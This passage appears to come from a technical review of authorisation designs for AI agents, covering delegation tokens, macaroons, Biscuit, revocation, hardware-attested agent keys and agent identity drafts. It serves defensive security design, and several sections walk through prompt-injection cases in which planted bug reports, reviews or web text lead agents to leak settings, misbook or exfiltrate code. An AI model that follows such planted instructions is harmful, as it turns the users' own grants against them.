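The hotel must confirm that the times are in order, that it trusts every issuer, that the receiver of each grant is the giver of the next, and that nobody has passed on more authority than they had. It must also enforce any constraints in the entries, check the signatures on entries that have them, and apply its own policy, such as a maximum length for the chain. Because the chain has its own field, these checks don't break the rule against using earlier "act" entries.

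The scope check has two weaknesses. Ruth's own permissions are not in the chain, so the hotel has to rely on the authorisation server to check that her grant to trip-agent-7 did not exceed them. The check also depends on shared names for permissions. Both entries above use "rooms:search", but if the hotel agent's company called the same permission "availability.read", a program would need a translation table to tell which scope was larger.

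Individual signatures are optional too, and without them the chain is only as trustworthy as the server that reported it. OIDC-A is a proposal by one person, Nagabhushanaradhya, who reports no tests of it.

### Narrowing a token without asking the issuer

Token exchange and OIDC-A both use an authorisation server for each new grant. This gives an organisation one place to set policy and simplifies revocation, but South notes that it adds delay. Some tokens let the holder make a copy with narrower permissions without contacting the server. *Macaroons*, a 2014 paper by Birgisson, Politz and colleagues at Google and two universities, introduced one such token, the macaroon.

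The service that will later accept the macaroon chooses an identifier and a secret key K. It then uses HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short tag. Nobody can compute the tag without the key or recover the key from the tag. Every restriction on the macaroon, called a caveat, goes through the same function, with the previous tag as the key:

```
t0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
t1 = HMAC(t0, caveat 1)
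t2 = HMAC(t1, caveat 2)
```

The macaroon contains only the identifier, the caveats and the latest tag. Whoever holds t2 can add a third caveat and compute t3, but cannot remove the second caveat, because that would require t1, which the macaroon no longer contains. The service knows K, so it can recompute the whole sequence of tags and compare the last one with the tag it received. It then checks every caveat against the request.

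Suppose a code host gives an agent read and write access to ten repositories. At 9:15 the agent's software wants a sub-agent to summarise the bug reports in one of them, which should take less than an hour. It adds three caveats and hands over the result:

```
identifier   7f3a
caveat 1     repository in {repo-01 ... repo-10}    (from the code host)
caveat 2     operation in {read, write}             (from the code host)
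caveat 3     repository = repo-04                   (from the agent's software)
caveat 4     operation = read                       (from the agent's software)
caveat 5     time < 10:15                           (from the agent's software)
tag          t5
```

| Sub-agent's request | Code host's decision |
|---|---|
| Read repo-04 at 9:40 | Accept |
| Write to repo-04 at 9:40 | Refuse because of caveat 4 |
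| Read repo-07 at 9:40 | Refuse because of caveat 3 |
| Read repo-04 at 10:30 | Refuse because of caveat 5 |

The original token covered twenty combinations of repository and operation, and the new one covers only one, for an hour. The sub-agent could add a sixth caveat allowing reading and writing, but this would have no effect because caveat 4 would still apply.

However, an agent that narrows a token still has the original, broad token. If it also reads text from strangers, an attacker can steer it into using that broad token. In the GitHub MCP demonstration, narrowing would have helped only if other software had done it beforehand and kept the original token out of the agent's reach.

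The notes in brackets above are not part of the macaroon, which doesn't record who added each caveat. Caveats can therefore narrow what a macaroon permits, but they don't identify who delegated to whom, as "sub" and "act" do. A caveat can require fresh proof from another service, for example that a particular user is logged in, but this only restricts who can use the macaroon and doesn't show who passed it on. Macaroons are also bearer tokens, and only the service that holds K can check one, so the sub-agent can't verify the macaroon it has received until it tries to use it.

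Biscuit, a later design first developed by the company Clever Cloud, removes that last limitation with public-key signatures. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) describes a signature that lets a holder add signed parts but lets nobody remove one. Anyone with the public keys can verify it. Clever Cloud also found macaroon caveats awkward because each service must design its own way of writing and testing them. Biscuit instead uses a common logic language, which can express more complicated rules, such as permissions that depend on a person's role. Biscuit is still a bearer token, according to the documentation of its Haskell library.

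The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts the Biscuit project, lists implementations in Rust, Java, Haskell, Python and JavaScript. Macaroons also have implementations but no formal standard, which Madden (2024) gives in a set of slides as a reason not to use them. The same slides show that macaroons can work alongside OAuth, with fields such as scope and expiry as caveats. If a caveat sets a new expiry time, the earlier of the two applies. South recommends both formats for networks of agents but gives no example of anyone using them that way.

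### A misled agent with a valid token

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. An agent under prompt injection fits the description well, and none of these token designs prevents this kind of trick.

Suppose an attacker files a bug report in repo-04 that contains instructions to copy the project's deployment settings into the summary. The sub-agent follows them and requests the settings file at 9:40. The code host accepts the request because it is a read, in the right repository and within the hour. Nothing in the request shows that it originated with an attacker. The settings will leak if the summary is posted somewhere public.

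The narrow token did limit the damage. With the original one, the attacker might have obtained files from all ten repositories and changed the code as well. South and colleagues likewise argue that resource permissions still constrain a model that somebody has tricked. They also write that structured scoping decreases the risk of prompt injection, but this is right only if "risk" means the likely damage, because scoping doesn't make the attack less likely to succeed.

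Limiting a token's scope helps less when the task itself needs a dangerous permission. Ruth's agent must be able to book a room, so a planted review can steer it to the attacker's overpriced hotel, though a spending limit caps the loss.

Permissions narrow as they pass down a delegation chain, but results return to agents with broader permissions. Suppose the hotel agent, which is only allowed to search, reads a hotel's description and returns it to trip-agent-7, which is allowed to book. If the description contains hidden instructions, they reach an agent with more authority than the one that found them. The OIDC-A checks would not detect this, since every grant in the chain is valid. Prasad and colleagues explicitly leave the safety of message contents outside the scope of their draft.

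The names in the token are more useful after the agent has acted, when somebody has to work out what happened and who should pay. South and colleagues discuss "apparent authority", a legal doctrine that can make a principal responsible for acts that a reasonable outsider would think the principal had authorised. A service that can verify a token has less need to judge by appearances. This might not help Ruth, because a hotel that checked her agent's valid token has a good argument that it was entitled to take the booking, even if the agent had been misled. South and colleagues say it is uncertain how courts will apply such doctrines to AI agents.

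### Consent fatigue

Asking the principal before each risky action works poorly as a safeguard when there are many such actions. According to South's white paper, a person with dozens of agents that make thousands of decisions a day is likely to start approving requests without reading them. The users who chose "Always Allow" in their coding tools were already doing this with a single agent.

South's alternatives all reduce the number of questions. An administrator can set a budget, a level of data access and a maximum request rate for software to enforce. Or Ruth can approve a general intention, such as "book my travel for the conference", which the system turns into specific permissions. A system can also estimate the risk of each action, allow routine ones and send unusual ones to a person for approval.

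Fixed limits seem the most dependable of these, because the service can enforce them without interpreting anything. Approving an intention brings back the translation problem, and Ruth may never see the resulting rules. Risk scoring depends on recognising the dangerous action. South and colleagues warned in the earlier paper that mistakes would either produce too many prompts or let critical operations through unnoticed. According to the white paper itself, giving a flexible agent permissions in advance also conflicts with the principle of granting only what a task requires. The white paper contains no measurements of how people respond to any of these arrangements.

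The remaining questions need reliable wording. CIBA lets the agent attach an explanation to its request, which South values because the user may have started the task days earlier. But an agent under prompt injection could write a reassuring explanation for a harmful action. Having the service generate the text from the actual request would be safer, because Ruth would then see the hotel's name and the price even if the agent had been manipulated.

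### Revocation along a chain

South calls revocation along a delegation chain a largely unsolved problem. Suppose Ruth withdraws trip-agent-7's permission at 9:20, after the hotel agent has exchanged its token for one that lasts until 9:30. Under the standard by Jones and colleagues, an exchange is a one-time event that creates no close link between the old token and the new one. A server may pass on the cancellation but does not have to, so the hotel agent may keep searching until 9:30.

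If the holder narrowed the token offline, the issuer may not know that the narrowed copy exists. According to Biscuit's Rust documentation, the token does not provide revocation by itself. Somebody must keep a record of cancelled tokens elsewhere, and every service that accepts the token needs an up-to-date copy of that record. The Haskell library can extract revocation identifiers from a token to compare with the record.

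Macaroons are easier to cancel in one respect, because all copies made from one begin with the same identifier. The code host in the earlier example could stop them all by refusing "7f3a", but that would also stop sub-agents that had done nothing wrong. For finer control, Birgisson and colleagues suggest a caveat that requires recent proof from a revocation-checking service. This works, but it brings back the online check that offline narrowing was meant to avoid. They also suggest making macaroons expire within seconds, which suits a quick search better than a job that lasts all afternoon.

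South points to the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation protocol that lets organisations tell one another about security events almost immediately. Another protocol, OpenID Provider Commands, lets a provider directly instruct a service to end a user's session. Both depend on every service in the chain taking part, and a service that has no connection to the provider won't receive its messages.

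If an attacker has taken over an agent, cancelling its tokens may not be enough, because the agent may be able to obtain new ones as long as it remains registered. South therefore separates revocation from "de-provisioning", which deletes the agent's identity and removes it from the access lists of every connected system. Within one company, a central identity system can send the instruction to do this. For a chain of agents from different companies, somebody first has to find out where the agent was registered.

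Since none of this is certain to happen quickly, South's cap on the number of operations is useful here too. In a chain of agents, though, the cap's effect depends on how operations are counted. If trip-agent-7 may make twenty searches and gives each of five sub-agents a copy of its token with the same limit, a hotel that counts each copy separately will allow a hundred searches. To enforce the original limit, the hotel would have to count all the searches against Ruth's original grant. If the sub-agents search at different hotels, the hotels would have to share the count.

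## The Agent Authenticator: keys in secure hardware and permissions signed by a person

A delegation token can name both Ruth and her agent, but it doesn't specify where to keep the agent's private key or how Ruth would sign the permissions she grants. The Agent Authenticator, a design Ganesan described in November 2026, addresses both questions. It adapts passkeys, which people use to sign in to websites without a password, and adds mandates that a person signs. Ganesan has not built a full version, so there are no performance figures or user tests.

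### Passkeys and why agents cannot use them

A passkey is a key pair that a device creates for one website. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the web standard for passkeys, uses the word "authenticator" for whatever holds the private key, such as a chip in a phone or a USB security key. When Ruth signs in to her airline:

1. The airline sends a random number, called a challenge.
2. Her browser adds the address of the site it is connected to and passes both to the authenticator.
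3. The authenticator finds the key it created for that site and asks Ruth for a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN.
4. It signs the challenge and the address, and the airline checks the signature against the public key it stored when Ruth registered.

A fake airline site can copy the page and fool Ruth. But the browser gives the authenticator the fake site's address, and the authenticator has no key for that address. Ruth can't give the key away by mistake either, because the authenticator never shows it to her.

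The standard requires a person to interact with the authenticator at each sign-in, which rules out an agent that works while its principal is asleep. A programmer could write a software authenticator that answers its own prompts, but each signature includes a flag for whether a user was present, so the program would give the airline false information. In an announcement by the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body that promotes passkeys, the password-manager company Dashlane describes work on letting agents use passkeys securely. An agent that uses Ruth's own passkey would still be impersonating her.

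### Who holds the keys

Suppose a developer named Omar maintains a software library called "tidemark". He asks a coding agent on his laptop to fix a bug and publish the new version. The design involves these parties:

- The agent is the process that the model drives, plus every program it starts. The design treats all of it as untrusted.
- The runtime is the software that launches the agent and owns its network connections.
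- The authenticator is a background program that runs outside the agent's user account or sandbox. It keeps keys in secure hardware, compares each request with the mandate, and signs or refuses.
- The services are the code host and the package registry.
- The approver is Omar, who has an ordinary passkey.

The central design decision is to have the runtime do what the browser does for passkeys. The runtime reads the service's address from the live encrypted connection and passes it to the authenticator, and the signature covers that address. The model can send a request to publish a package, but it can't choose which service the signature works for. If a planted bug report sends the agent to a copy of the registry at another address, the authenticator has no key for that address.

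This is harder for a runtime than for a browser, because a browser makes its own connections, while a coding agent starts other programs, such as the version-control tool git, that make theirs. In Ganesan's design, git asks the authenticator for credentials through git's existing plug-in system. But the runtime is supposed to read the address from a connection encrypted with TLS, and git often connects over SSH, which doesn't use TLS. The paper doesn't explain how the runtime would get the address in that case.

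There are four kinds of key, and the model has access to none of them:

| Key | Location | Purpose | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver key | Omar's phone or security key | Signs mandates and approvals | Long |
| Authenticator identity key | The laptop's secure hardware | Identifies the authenticator | Life of the device |
| Agent credential key, one for each agent and service | The laptop's secure hardware | Signs requests to that service | Until the mandate expires or somebody revokes it; in the cloud, one task |
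| Evidence key | The laptop's secure hardware | Signs records of what the agent did | Replaced regularly |

Ganesan recommends that the approver's passkey stay on one device. Many passkeys sync through a cloud account, and someone who took over that account might be able to sign mandates as Omar.

### Attestation and the four assurance levels

A signature proves that the signer can use the private key, but the code host may also want to know whether that key is in a chip or in a file that malware could copy. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an IETF document, describe how a service can find out:

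1. The attester, in this case Omar's laptop, produces evidence about itself. Typically this includes signed measurements, such as hashes of the software it has loaded.
2. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values, which are the measurements expected from a device in good condition. It also relies on endorsements, such as a manufacturer's certificate that a certain signing key exists only inside one of its chips.
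3. The verifier issues a result, and the code host applies its own policy to decide whether the result is good enough.

The laptop can collect the result and show it to several services, as a traveller shows a passport. Or it can send the evidence to the code host, which forwards it to the verifier. Sending evidence this way may reveal details of the laptop to every service it contacts.

Code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the operating system, and that program then measures the operating system before running it. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip in many PCs, relies on another component to supply these measurements, so the verifier must trust that component as well as the chip.

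Evidence formats vary by manufacturer, and few services will want to learn them all. The Agent Authenticator therefore converts the evidence into a common format with one of four assurance levels, which a verifier checks:

| Level | Protection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL3 | Keys in a protected processor area that also isolates the agent's code; measurements cover the runtime | Cloud server with AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX |
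| AL2 | Keys in dedicated secure hardware; no isolation for the other software on the machine | PC with a TPM 2.0 chip; Apple device with a Secure Enclave |
| AL1 | Keys in the operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or only a cloud provider's statement of which program is running | Ordinary cloud job with a workload identity |
| AL0 | Keys in software | Key file on a disk |

The registry could then require AL2 and human approval for publishing, without knowing anything about Apple's or Intel's formats. But a service could easily overestimate AL2, which guarantees only that nobody can copy the key out of the laptop. A laptop infected with malware can still qualify. Only AL3 covers the software that requests signatures, and a developer's laptop will typically reach AL2.

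There is no complete Agent Authenticator to test, but Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tried a related form of attestation on a single workstation. The aim was to tie the record of an agent's action to the state of the machine that produced it. Sokolov used a program that imitates a TPM and stored a digest representing the AI model in one of its measurement registers. The imitation chip then signed its measurements together with a hash of the action's outcome and a fresh random number from the checker. Sokolov ran four cases:

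| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Correct measurements and a fresh number | Attested |
| A different digest in the model's register | Contested: the signature was valid but the measurements did not match |
| The signed statement from the first case, replayed in answer to a new number | Expired |
| A forged outcome presented with the signed statement from the first case | Rejected |

The trial shows that the steps work together and that the checker can distinguish a changed measurement from an old one. It provides no evidence that real hardware resists tampering, because the chip was simulated in software. Sokolov used a placeholder for the model's digest instead of computing it from a model file, and the action record was synthetic. The checker also ignored manufacturers' endorsements, which real attestation depends on. Sokolov acknowledges all of this and calls the result a feasibility demonstration.

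Even a version with a real chip couldn't measure the models behind many coding agents, because those models run on an AI company's servers and not on Omar's laptop. It also wouldn't detect prompt injection, since the agent's software is the same before and after the agent reads the planted text.

### One task from registration to revocation

Before the agent can do anything at the code host, the runtime asks the code host to register a new credential and receives a one-off number. The authenticator creates a key pair for this service in the laptop's chip. It produces attestation that includes the number, so that nobody can pass off old evidence as new. Then it drafts a mandate and shows it to Omar in plain language, on the laptop or on his phone. The contents might be as follows (all values are made up):

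```
agent key         5c1e...
authenticator     Omar's laptop, at least AL2
service           codehost.example
permitted         read "tidemark"; push branches; open pull requests
needs approval    merge into the main branch
sub-delegation    yes
expires           Friday 18:00
```

Omar signs the mandate with his passkey. A passkey normally signs a random challenge, and the passkey vendor Corbado points out that such a signature proves nothing about any document the person was reading. Ganesan uses the mandate's hash as the challenge instead. The code host can compute the same hash from its copy of the mandate and confirm that Omar's passkey signed that exact text. This works with the phones and security keys people already own.

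However, the hash can't prove what Omar saw. Many security keys have no screen, so he depends on the software on his laptop or phone to display the real mandate. Another difficulty, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that the W3C standard restricts a passkey to the site that registered it. If Omar signs with his code-host passkey, the request for his signature must come from the code host's own page or app, not from a background program on his laptop. If he signs with a passkey from his employer's login system, the code host needs some other way to confirm that the key is his.

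Omar goes through the same steps for the package registry, with a mandate that requires approval for publishing. Each service has its own key, so an agent that uses eight services needs eight registrations.

#### A routine request

The agent fixes the bug and wants to push a branch. The authenticator checks that the mandate permits this action at this service and has not expired, and that the laptop still meets AL2. It then signs a structure called AgentData, which contains:

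- the code host's address and its challenge
- the action
- the identifier of the agent's credential and the hash of the mandate
- the assurance level
- a counter that rises with every signature
- one flag for "within the mandate" and another for "a person approved this action"

Only the first flag is set, and Omar sees no prompt. The code host checks the signature and every field, including whether the mandate permits the action, and refuses the request if any check fails. If the counter has not risen, the code host assumes somebody has cloned the key, and this triggers revocation. That could happen by mistake, because agents often send several requests at once. If request 42 arrives before request 41, the counter will seem to go backwards, and the paper doesn't say how the code host should handle this.

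If the checks pass, the code host issues a short-lived access token and uses DPoP to bind it to the agent's key, so each use of the token needs a fresh signature from Omar's chip. Fett and colleagues describe how an attacker who controls the client for a few minutes can get around this by having it sign requests dated in the future, then taking the signatures away and using them later. A service can prevent this by requiring each signature to include an unpredictable number that it has recently sent. DPoP leaves this optional, and Ganesan doesn't specify whether services must do it.

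#### A request that needs approval

Publishing is on the registry mandate's approval list, so the authenticator sends a summary of the action to Omar's phone. His passkey signs the hash of the AgentData for this one request. Because the AgentData includes the registry's single-use challenge, nobody can reuse the approval for another release. The procedure is the same if the agent runs on a remote server, since the approval request still goes to Omar's phone.

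How much the approval protects Omar depends on how precisely the AgentData describes the action. If it contains "publish tidemark 2.4.1" but nothing about the files, an agent under prompt injection could add malicious code to the package and Omar's approval would still be valid. DPoP would not detect the change, because its signature does not cover the request body. Adding a hash of the package to the AgentData would ensure that the registry publishes the files Omar approved, but he would still have to read the code to know whether it was safe.

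#### Sub-delegation and revocation

The agent now tries to delegate a long set of tests to a second agent in the cloud. The cloud agent gets a new key and a child mandate, while the laptop's key stays on the laptop. The child mandate can't allow any service, action or time that the parent doesn't, and it can't lower the minimum assurance level. Omar's mandate requires AL2, so an ordinary cloud job at AL1 can't run the tests.

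It is unclear who signs the child mandate. Ganesan defines a mandate as a statement a person signs, which suggests Omar gets a prompt for every sub-agent. If the first agent's authenticator signs instead, Omar gets fewer prompts but has approved only the general permission to delegate.

The credential stops working when the mandate expires on Friday. It is revoked sooner if an administrator revokes it, Omar's company login session is cancelled, or a repeat of the attestation fails. The authenticator receives cancellation messages through the Shared Signals Framework and destroys the affected keys. An offline laptop will miss the message, but the code host can still refuse the credential because it checks for revocation first. The paper doesn't specify whether revoking the laptop agent's credential also revokes the cloud agent's. If it doesn't, the cloud agent could continue until its own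 mandate expires.

The authenticator also writes a signed record whenever it signs or refuses a request. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, and the authenticator sends the latest hash with every signed request. The services keep these hashes, which would expose any later change to the records on Omar's laptop. An administrator could stop the authenticator, but this would leave a visible gap in the records. Actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file, appear only if the runtime reports them, and the authenticator labels those entries as less trustworthy.

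### How well the design resists four attackers

Ganesan judges from reading the incident reports that the design would have blocked three of the five incidents in the paper and contained the other two. The security argument is also informal, but a formal analysis with a protocol-checking program is planned.

The argument is most convincing against an attacker who runs a fake server or records traffic. Any signature the attacker captures contains the real service's address and a single-use challenge. Even if the fake server forwards a live challenge from the real registry, the runtime reports the fake server's address, and the authenticator has no key for that address. Passkeys protect people from phishing in the same way.

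Another attacker might alter the software image from which a cloud machine starts. The agent's keys are released only to a machine whose measurements match the expected ones, so a machine started from the altered image doesn't get them. This protection exists only at AL3, and somebody must record the correct measurements for each new version of the image. If the attacker changes the image before the measurements are recorded, the verifier will accept the malicious version as the correct one.

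An attacker who plants text for the agent to read can't get a key, but can misuse whatever the mandate allows. If Omar's mandate covers a private repository and a public one, the attacker could get the agent to copy private data into the public one, as happened in the GitHub MCP demonstration. Ganesan relies on narrow mandates to limit this damage. But a mandate governs only requests that need a credential. The agent could upload Omar's private code to an attacker's public web server without logging in to anything, and the request would never pass through the authenticator. Stopping that would take separate limits on the agent's network connections.

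The design is weakest against malicious code that runs under the same user account as the agent. The chip prevents such code from copying the keys, but the code can still request signatures. DPoP has the same weakness.

As a defence, the Agent Authenticator signs only for processes that descend from one it launched. The paper's example of this attacker is the install script of a compromised package. If Omar installs the package himself in another window, the script doesn't descend from the agent, so the authenticator refuses its requests. But coding agents routinely install packages themselves, and a script that the agent starts would pass this check. It could then do anything that the mandate allows without approval. It would still need Omar to approve the release before it could publish infected packages as the Shai-Hulud worm did.

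Ganesan lists weak process identification as a limitation, because most desktop operating systems can't attest which process requested a signature. One suggestion is to run each agent in a small virtual machine with its own attestation. That would separate the agent from Omar's other programs, but an install script the agent ran would still share its virtual machine.

*Delegated authority, running locally* (Culea, 2026) describes a similar arrangement from the password-manager company 1Password. A trusted app keeps a key in secure hardware and checks the calling program's code signature before issuing each credential. Culea concedes that this check is not hardware-backed proof, and that other programs under the same account can read tokens from memory while they are valid. The check probably wouldn't stop the install script either, since such scripts usually run inside a legitimate, signed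 program. To limit the damage, credentials expire quickly, after about a minute for a token tied to one call and a quarter of an hour for an access token.

The paper's threat model excludes attackers with administrator rights, who Ganesan acknowledges could defeat the process check. Security papers commonly exclude such attackers, but many developers are administrators of their own laptops. A malicious program that tricks Omar into entering his password once may gain those rights. It still couldn't copy the keys, but it could get the authenticator to sign for it. The model also excludes physical attacks on the chip, a compromised identity provider, and an approver who knowingly accepts a harmful action.

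### Careless approval and slow adoption

Omar may also approve a harmful action without reading the prompt. The design prompts him only for the actions that the mandate lists, and Ganesan says user studies are needed to show whether people read the prompts carefully. A short list reduces consent fatigue but lets planted text or a malicious script trigger more actions without Omar's approval.

Companies already sell parts of this design. *Yubico, IBM and Auth0 partner on human-in-the-loop agentic AI security* (Gliddon, 2026) describes a system in which agents do routine tasks alone and a person with a hardware key approves risky ones. The security keys that Yubico (2026) began shipping in July include preview support for signing particular actions as well as logins. According to Biometric Update, the proposed extension creates a separate key for signing actions, so the login key doesn't become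 a general signing key. That may suit mandates better than putting a hash where the login challenge normally goes. The FIDO Alliance has also started a working group on how users can authorise agents. Ganesan knows of no product that combines an attested hardware key for the agent with a passkey-signed mandate in one credential.

The full protection also depends on services accepting these signatures. If a service supports none of the required mechanisms, the authenticator can obtain an old-style token, keep it away from the model, and record the action at AL1 or lower. This is much like a password vault, which Ganesan criticises because the secrets in it remain bearer tokens. The fallback could be common at first, because many of the MCP servers in Skverer's sample relied on static credentials.

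## Two Internet-Drafts: a lasting identity in a chip and a proof tied to one session

Under the Agent Authenticator, an agent's key for a service lasts as long as the agent's mandate, for example, until Friday evening. Two proposals from 2026 use very different lifetimes. Christopher Drake's would give each agent an identity that never expires, anchored in a security chip. A. Okutomi's would have a service accept an agent for one connection at a time and check everything again on the next.

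Both proposals are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF. They are "individual" drafts, meaning that no IETF group has adopted them. An Internet-Draft carries no endorsement and expires after six months unless its author posts a new version. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) describes the registry. Its latest version, 05, dates from 27 October 2026, expires on 30 April 2027 and is intended for "Experimental" status. *A Verifier-Side Acceptance Profile for Channel-Bound Agent Identity and Authorization* (Okutomi, 2026) sets out the one-connection rules. Version 06 dates from July 2026, expires on 31 January 2027 and is intended for "Informational" status. Even if the IETF published the documents, neither status would make them internet standards.

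### A permanent name for an agent

If Omar's coding agent joined Drake's registry, it would receive an "aid" (agent identity) identifier that looks like this:

```
urn:aid:global:id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg
```

The last part of the identifier is 20 random consonants from a 19-letter alphabet, which allows about 3.8 × 10²⁵ combinations. The registry never reassigns an identifier, even after the agent stops operating. Drake rejects web addresses as identifiers because people lease domain names, and a lapsed one can pass to somebody else.

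The identifiers are designed not to spell words. They are free and permanent, so people would otherwise register thousands and keep the attractive ones. An agent can also have a readable name, called a handle, which registrars may charge for.

To use the identity, the agent signs a challenge and receives an OAuth token with the identifier in its "sub" field. Drake suggests a token lifetime of about five minutes. The token is bound to a key, and the agent usually proves it holds that key by signing each request. The signature covers the full address and, unlike DPoP's, a hash of the body.

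But the "sub" field identifies the agent, and no field identifies Omar. Drake leaves the agent's permissions and its relationships with people to separate credentials, so the code host also needs a delegation token or a mandate. The registry provides a lasting identifier and a record of the keys that have been linked to it, but gives no assurance about the agent's behaviour.

### How the chip anchors the identity

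Suppose Omar's laptop has a TPM. The chip contains a secret seed from which it derives an "endorsement key", and the manufacturer issues a certificate for that key. Enrolment works roughly as follows:

1. The registrar, the company that enrols the agent, checks the certificate against a list of accepted manufacturers.
2. It sends a random value that only the chip with the certified key can decrypt. The chip uses this value to prove that it has just derived the endorsement key from its seed and created a second key, with which the agent will sign.
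3. The registrar computes a hash of the public endorsement key, called the fingerprint.
4. The registry operator looks for the fingerprint in an index of every chip that has ever enrolled. If it is new, the operator issues an identifier and reserves the chip for it permanently.

A TPM often has certified keys for several algorithms. If each registrar accepted whichever key the agent offered, one chip could have several identities, so Drake allows only one kind of key. For a USB security key, the fingerprint comes from the serial number in the manufacturer's signed attestation.

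Drake has tried the proof in step 2 on four TPMs. The working registrar still uses an older method.

### Who runs the registry

The scheme is organised like the internet domain name system. A governance authority sets policy, accredits the other parties and keeps the list of accepted manufacturers. One registry operator maintains the records and the index of chips. Competing registrars enrol agents and issue tokens. An agent can move to another registrar by signing a request, and normally does not need the old registrar's consent.

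In the May version, Drake allowed several registry operators and let any domain owner run a separate namespace, so one chip could have obtained an identity in each. The October version prevents this with a single index, so the registry is now "federated" only in its registrars. That makes the operator a single point of failure, and Drake proposes keeping protected copies of the data from which a successor could restore the service.

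The governance authority doesn't exist yet. Drake runs the beta registrar (1id.com), a reference version of the registry, and the two services listed as accepting the identities (an email service and a chat platform for agents). The draft shows that one person has built much of the system, but it gives no user numbers and doesn't show that independent companies would take part.

### Repair, replacement and loss

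If a repair shop replaces Omar's motherboard, it usually replaces the TPM too. The agent keeps its identifier only if it has already enrolled another device, such as a USB security key. It signs a request with that device, enrols the new TPM and disables the old one. The registry never lets another identity use the old chip.

If a device is lost or fails and no second device was enrolled, nobody can restore control of the identity, even with proof of purchase. The record stays in the registry, but the agent can't use it. Drake chose this rule so that an attacker can't claim to have lost a device and enrol a new one under the same identity. The rule is harsh on anyone who didn't prepare for an ordinary hardware failure.

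A spare key is also a risk, because any active key can authorise changes. Someone who stole the USB key could add a device and disable Omar's laptop. Drake offers an optional hold, under which such changes also need a release from the registrar.

Second-hand hardware is also a problem. Whoever holds the chip can sign as the agent until somebody disables it. If the previous owner did disable it, the chip remains reserved, so the buyer can't use it to enrol an agent at the highest level of assurance.

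### What a thousand identities would cost

Drake's main argument for chips concerns Sybil attacks. In the May version, creating N identities required N physical devices, which Drake said made large-scale fraud "economically infeasible". The October version makes a narrower claim, limited to two of its five tiers:

| Tier | Where the key is | What another identity requires |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | Physical TPM | Another certified chip |
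| Portable | USB security key or smart card | Another certified device |
| Enclave | Secure area of a processor, such as Apple's Secure Enclave | Possibly just another key on the same device |
| Virtual | Simulated TPM or a key that a cloud provider protects | Another virtual key |
| Declared | Ordinary software | Another key file |

Ganesan puts TPMs and Apple's Secure Enclave at the same assurance level because both stop people from copying keys. Drake separates them because a device that protects keys well may still create any number of them. On Apple devices, 1id.com accepts the agent's unverified claim at enrolment that its key is in the enclave, and afterwards checks only that the key hasn't changed.

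With physical chips, the attack is profitable if each identity earns more than its hardware and setup cost. Drake gives no prices, but if a security key cost, say, 30 euros, an operator who wanted a thousand agents to praise one hotel would have to spend 30,000 euros. That would deter most hotels, but not a fraud ring that expected to make 200,000 euros.

The cost per attack may be lower than this, because the same thousand identities can work at many services. The registry keeps no record of behaviour, so a hotel site that bans an identity protects other sites only if it tells them. But after a ban, the attacker can't reuse the chip under a new name. This permanent reservation seems to me the most useful part of the scheme, because the attacker has to pay for another chip to start again.

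Some attackers wouldn't have to buy chips. A company with 50,000 laptops already owns 50,000 of them. Someone who has infected thousands of computers might be able to enrol their TPMs, and each owner's chip would then be tied to whatever history the attacker had given it. An attacker could also get an identity for the price of renting a physical server for an hour, if the provider lets customers use the TPM.

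Drake acknowledges that a dishonest registrar could invent fingerprints and label software keys as chip-held, and that the central index would not detect this. Accreditation and audits are the only protection, so the hardware tiers are no more reliable than the registrars a service chooses to trust.

#### Cloud fleets and agents without their own chip

A virtual TPM is software, so whoever controls the host machine can create as many as they like. Drake therefore does not claim that virtual keys resist Sybil attacks by that operator. A customer who rents virtual machines must pay for each one, but the cloud provider sets that price and can change it.

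This is a problem for honest cloud users. Suppose the travel company behind trip-agent-7 runs 2,000 agents on 40 servers. The servers' TPMs can normally support 40 sovereign identities. For the other 1,960, the company would have to plug in security keys or accept the virtual tier. An airline that requires physical chips would turn most of these agents away, while one that accepts virtual keys gives up the protection the chips were supposed to provide.

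The company could instead use one identity for the whole fleet. The chip limits how many identities an operator can have but not how many agents share each one, and Drake permits sharing because an identity belongs to an independently accountable actor, not to every running process. A shared identity would also suit Ruth's four-minute agent, which hardly needs a permanent name. But the airline would then see the same identity for all 2,000 agents and couldn't tell from it which one had made a bad booking.

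An agent with no secure hardware can enrol in the declared tier with a software key. Registrars may limit how many such identities they issue, but Drake doesn't count those limits as part of the assurance. A service could admit agents from every tier and set different limits for each, as Drake's email service does with sending limits. That seems a sensible use of a cost barrier, because a newcomer without a chip can still use the service within limits, and a spammer gains less from each free identity.

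### Context diversion

A service can correctly identify an agent and still give it the wrong customer's data. Okutomi calls this kind of failure "context diversion", which occurs when a service accepts genuine credentials for a customer, agent, task or target other than the intended one.

Suppose a bakery and a bicycle shop use the same online invoicing service. In such a service each customer is a "tenant", whose data should be invisible to the others. Both businesses employ the same bookkeeper, whose agent connects to work on the bakery's accounts and presents the following (all values are made up):

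```
grant       tenant = bakery; read invoices; agent key 9f20...
key proof   signed with 9f20... on this connection
request     read invoices; tenant = bicycle-shop
```

The wrong tenant in the request might result from a bug in the agent's software or from text planted in one of the bakery's invoices. Either way, the grant's signature is valid and the agent holds the key. If the service checks only those two things and then looks up the tenant named in the request, it will send out the bicycle shop's invoices, even though no one has forged or stolen anything.

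Okutomi's solution separates "observed" values, which arrive with the request or the credentials, from "expected" values, which the service determines for itself. The service looks up the requested invoices in its own records and finds that they belong to the bicycle shop. The grant names a different tenant, the bakery, so the service refuses the request. The agent can't change the expected tenant by putting another name in the request.

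Many developers would rightly regard this as an ordinary permission check. Okutomi accepts that the rules are unnecessary where one protocol already makes the complete decision in one place. The danger is greater when one component checks the token, another checks the hardware and a third reads the tenant from the request, because each can do its job correctly without anyone comparing the results.

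### What the service must match

Before accepting the agent, the service must establish that all the evidence describes the same interaction:

| Evidence | What the service checks | What it would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Authority grant | A trusted issuer signed it for this service, it names the agent's key, and it has not expired | A grant meant for the bakery's tax service |
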